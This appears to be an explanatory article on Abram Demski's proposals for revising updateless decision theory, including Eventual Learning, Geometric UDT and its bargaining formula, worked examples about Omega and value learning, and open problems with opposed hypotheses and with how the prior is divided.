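Demski wanted agents to be able to revise even a prior that already includes every relevant possibility. He imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. A UDT agent pays forever, because the bargain looks as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers said they would happily keep paying, and he conceded that the example mainly appeals to people who already share his intuition.

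He then defined a condition called Eventual Learning. Let *P*ₜ be the agent's prior after updating on everything it has observed up to time *t*. At time *t*, the agent follows UDT but uses *P*_f(t) as its prior, where *f*(*t*) is an earlier time that keeps advancing without limit. The agent is updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each one, so at some point it stops paying Omega for the same coin toss. Demski presents this condition as a way to expose UDT's failure to learn, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

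In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Cole Wyeth suggests a simpler cutoff. Wyeth argues that a UDT agent with a very broad prior gives up some value in the real universe to do better in universes that its designers already know aren't real. Designers should therefore build AIs that keep updating at least until they know what people know. A person who wants to follow UDT should likewise start from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything she knows now.

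Defenders of UDT usually answer that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied that nobody had proved a UDT agent would want to stay as it is, and he suspected that one with a broad prior would not. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later sketched some basic results in *Understanding Trust* (2025) about when several versions of UDT would preserve themselves.

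Garrabrant and Diffractor had both suggested to Demski that an agent could treat its uncertainty as a bargaining problem. He tried this on a case in which Omega makes five visits. The agent starts with $500 and chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth after the two results of the toss:

| Payments | Wealth if the toss is lucky | Wealth if it is unlucky | Product |
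|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas plain UDT would pay all five times. But this result depends on a fallback of $0 for both branches. If the fallback were to refuse every time and keep the $500, any payment would leave the unlucky branch worse off, so the agent would never pay.

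Soto objected that Demski still seemed to want the benefits of both updating and not updating. Demski answered that an agent facing many such offers can accept some and refuse others, and so get some of each benefit. Soto replied that the agent still has to give up one benefit or the other with each offer. They largely agreed about the facts but differed over whether general theory could help an agent choose.

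### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's next proposal came from a problem about value learning, in which an AI finds out what people value by observing them. Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, with a 50% chance of each, and a superintelligent AI will discover which within seconds. It can then fill the universe with either. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. A universe filled with the one they don't value is worth nothing.

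Here a UDT agent learns, because the best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to value. But *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) also considers "nosy neighbors", a term from Diffractor for hypotheses about values that cover other possible worlds too. If humans value puppies in this sense, it also matters to them how many puppies the AI would have made in a world where humans valued rainbows. The two versions have these expected values:

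| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the UDT agent always makes rainbows, even after it learns that humans value puppies. Demski doesn't think an AI's designers can simply exclude such hypotheses, because human values may be nosy. For example, someone who cares about patterns in abstract mathematics cares about other worlds in this sense, because mathematics contains descriptions of those worlds.

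### The formula

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as the players in a bargaining problem. The payoff of a hypothesis is the utility that the agent would expect from a policy if that hypothesis were true. The agent chooses as follows:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on.
2. Take as the fallback the policy *π*_b that an ordinary updating agent would follow. This could be EDT with updating, or Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.
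3. Choose the policy *π* that maximizes the product of the gains over the fallback:

∏ᵢ [E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, *π*) − E(*u* | *H*ᵢ, *π*_b)]

Here *u* is utility, and ∏ means the agent multiplies the gains of all the hypotheses. In a second version, the agent first raises each gain to the power P(*H*ᵢ), the probability of that hypothesis. This makes the answer depend less on how finely the prior is divided into hypotheses.

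In Demski's nosy example, no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the agent makes whatever humans value. A small change makes a trade possible. Suppose each world has a rainy half and a dry half. If humans value rainbows, filling the rainy half with rainbows is worth 70 and filling the dry half is worth 30. If humans value puppies, filling the rainy half with puppies is worth 10 and filling the dry half is worth 20. Each hypothesis has a probability of 50%, is nosy and gives the two worlds equal weight.

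| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average | Gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Make what humans value (fallback)** | 100 | 30 | 65 | 0 and 0 |
| **Rainbows in both rainy halves, puppies in both dry halves** | 140 | 40 | 90 | 40 and 10 |
| **Always make rainbows** | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 and −30 |

Plain UDT picks the third policy, which has the highest average. Geometric UDT rejects that policy because one hypothesis loses, and picks the second, where the product of the gains is 400.

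The formula needs a condition that rules out losses because, as a commenter pointed out, two losses multiply to a positive number. If the AI did nothing, the "gains" would be −100 and −30, with a product of 3,000. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) therefore has each player discard every option worse than its fallback before the gains are multiplied.

Geometric UDT still produces a policy that some UDT agent would choose, because under broad mathematical conditions a policy on the Pareto frontier maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. In this example, probabilities of 20% for rainbows and 80% for puppies work, giving the three policies averages of 44, 60 and 40. Demski calls such probabilities a "fair" prior, rather than the agent's "honest" prior of 50% each. The agent uses its honest prior to work out the fallback, and then acts as if it believed the fair one.

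A commenter thought plain UDT was right to make only rainbows, because if it doesn't matter which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the 50% expresses uncertainty about what people truly value, and that Geometric UDT is better for those true values, whatever they are. That is correct compared with the updating policy, but not compared with plain UDT, which gives people 200 instead of 140 if they value rainbows. Geometric UDT does protect people from getting nothing if they value puppies.

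### Geometric rationality

The name comes from *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of posts about methods that tend to maximize a geometric expectation. An ordinary expectation multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. A geometric one raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, so a single outcome of zero makes the expectation zero. Garrabrant's examples include Nash bargaining, Thompson sampling and Kelly betting, which sets stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

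Demski borrows the idea of multiplying, but calls the connection "a bit weak". Garrabrant rejects independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the standard conditions under which an agent's choices maximize the expected value of a single utility function. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two options never reverses a preference between them.

In Garrabrant's example, Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and the couple would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. The couple plan to move to California if he gets the job and, because this already favors Bob, to Atlanta if he doesn't. Adding the chance of California reverses their choice between Atlanta and Boston, which violates independence.

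Demski says that Geometric UDT satisfies the standard axioms, because its policy maximizes expected utility under the fair prior. This is true once the fair prior is fixed, but the agent derives that prior from the gains available in a particular problem, so a new option can change it.

### Hypotheses with opposed interests

Two opposed hypotheses can make the formula useless. Suppose the agent also gives a small probability to each of two more hypotheses: that humans want as much blue paint as possible, and that they want as little as possible. Any gain for one is a loss for the other. The trade between puppies and rainbows leaves the amount of paint unchanged, so it still benefits two hypotheses and harms none, but the product is now 40 × 10 × 0 × 0, which is zero. The fallback also scores zero, so the formula no longer prefers the trade.

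Weighting the gains by probability doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A commenter asked whether ignoring such a pair would be an improvement, and Demski agreed that it seemed so.

If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can help one without harming another, and there is nothing to trade. Demski expects this to be common in machine learning, where systems consider very broad sets of hypotheses. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto optimal only for a "winning coalition", a smaller set of hypotheses designed to include human values with very high probability. He doesn't say how to choose this set. The designer would have to leave out the opposite of human values without knowing exactly what human values are.

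### How to divide the prior

The answer also depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. In a single counterfactual mugging, an agent that treats the two results of the coin toss as separate hypotheses refuses to pay, because paying would lose $100 under one of them. An agent that puts both results into one hypothesis pays, because paying gains $4,950 on average.

The same choice matters when the agent faces someone else. In Alice's game of Chicken, the updating policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, which gives her −1 against either kind of predictor. Always daring would raise this to 0 against the normal one and lower it to −10 against the crazy one. If she treats the two as separate hypotheses, she swerves under Geometric UDT, even if she thinks crazy predictors are one in a million. This avoids a reckless commitment but lets any normal predictor bully her. If she puts both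 kinds into one hypothesis, she follows plain UDT and dares whenever the chance of a crazy predictor is below 1/10. Soto's trade-off therefore remains, and how the agent divides its prior determines whether it can be bullied or risks the −10 payoff.

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost of UDT", since CDT and EDT require only the agent's current beliefs. He suggests dividing the prior according to what the agent is morally uncertain about. An agent certain of its values would have a single hypothesis and follow plain UDT. An agent that treated every fact as relevant to what it should care about would update on everything, and could then refuse Omega because it cares only about the world it is really in. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details. LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, whose description he edited in May 2026,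 lists Geometric UDT as the most recent proposal.
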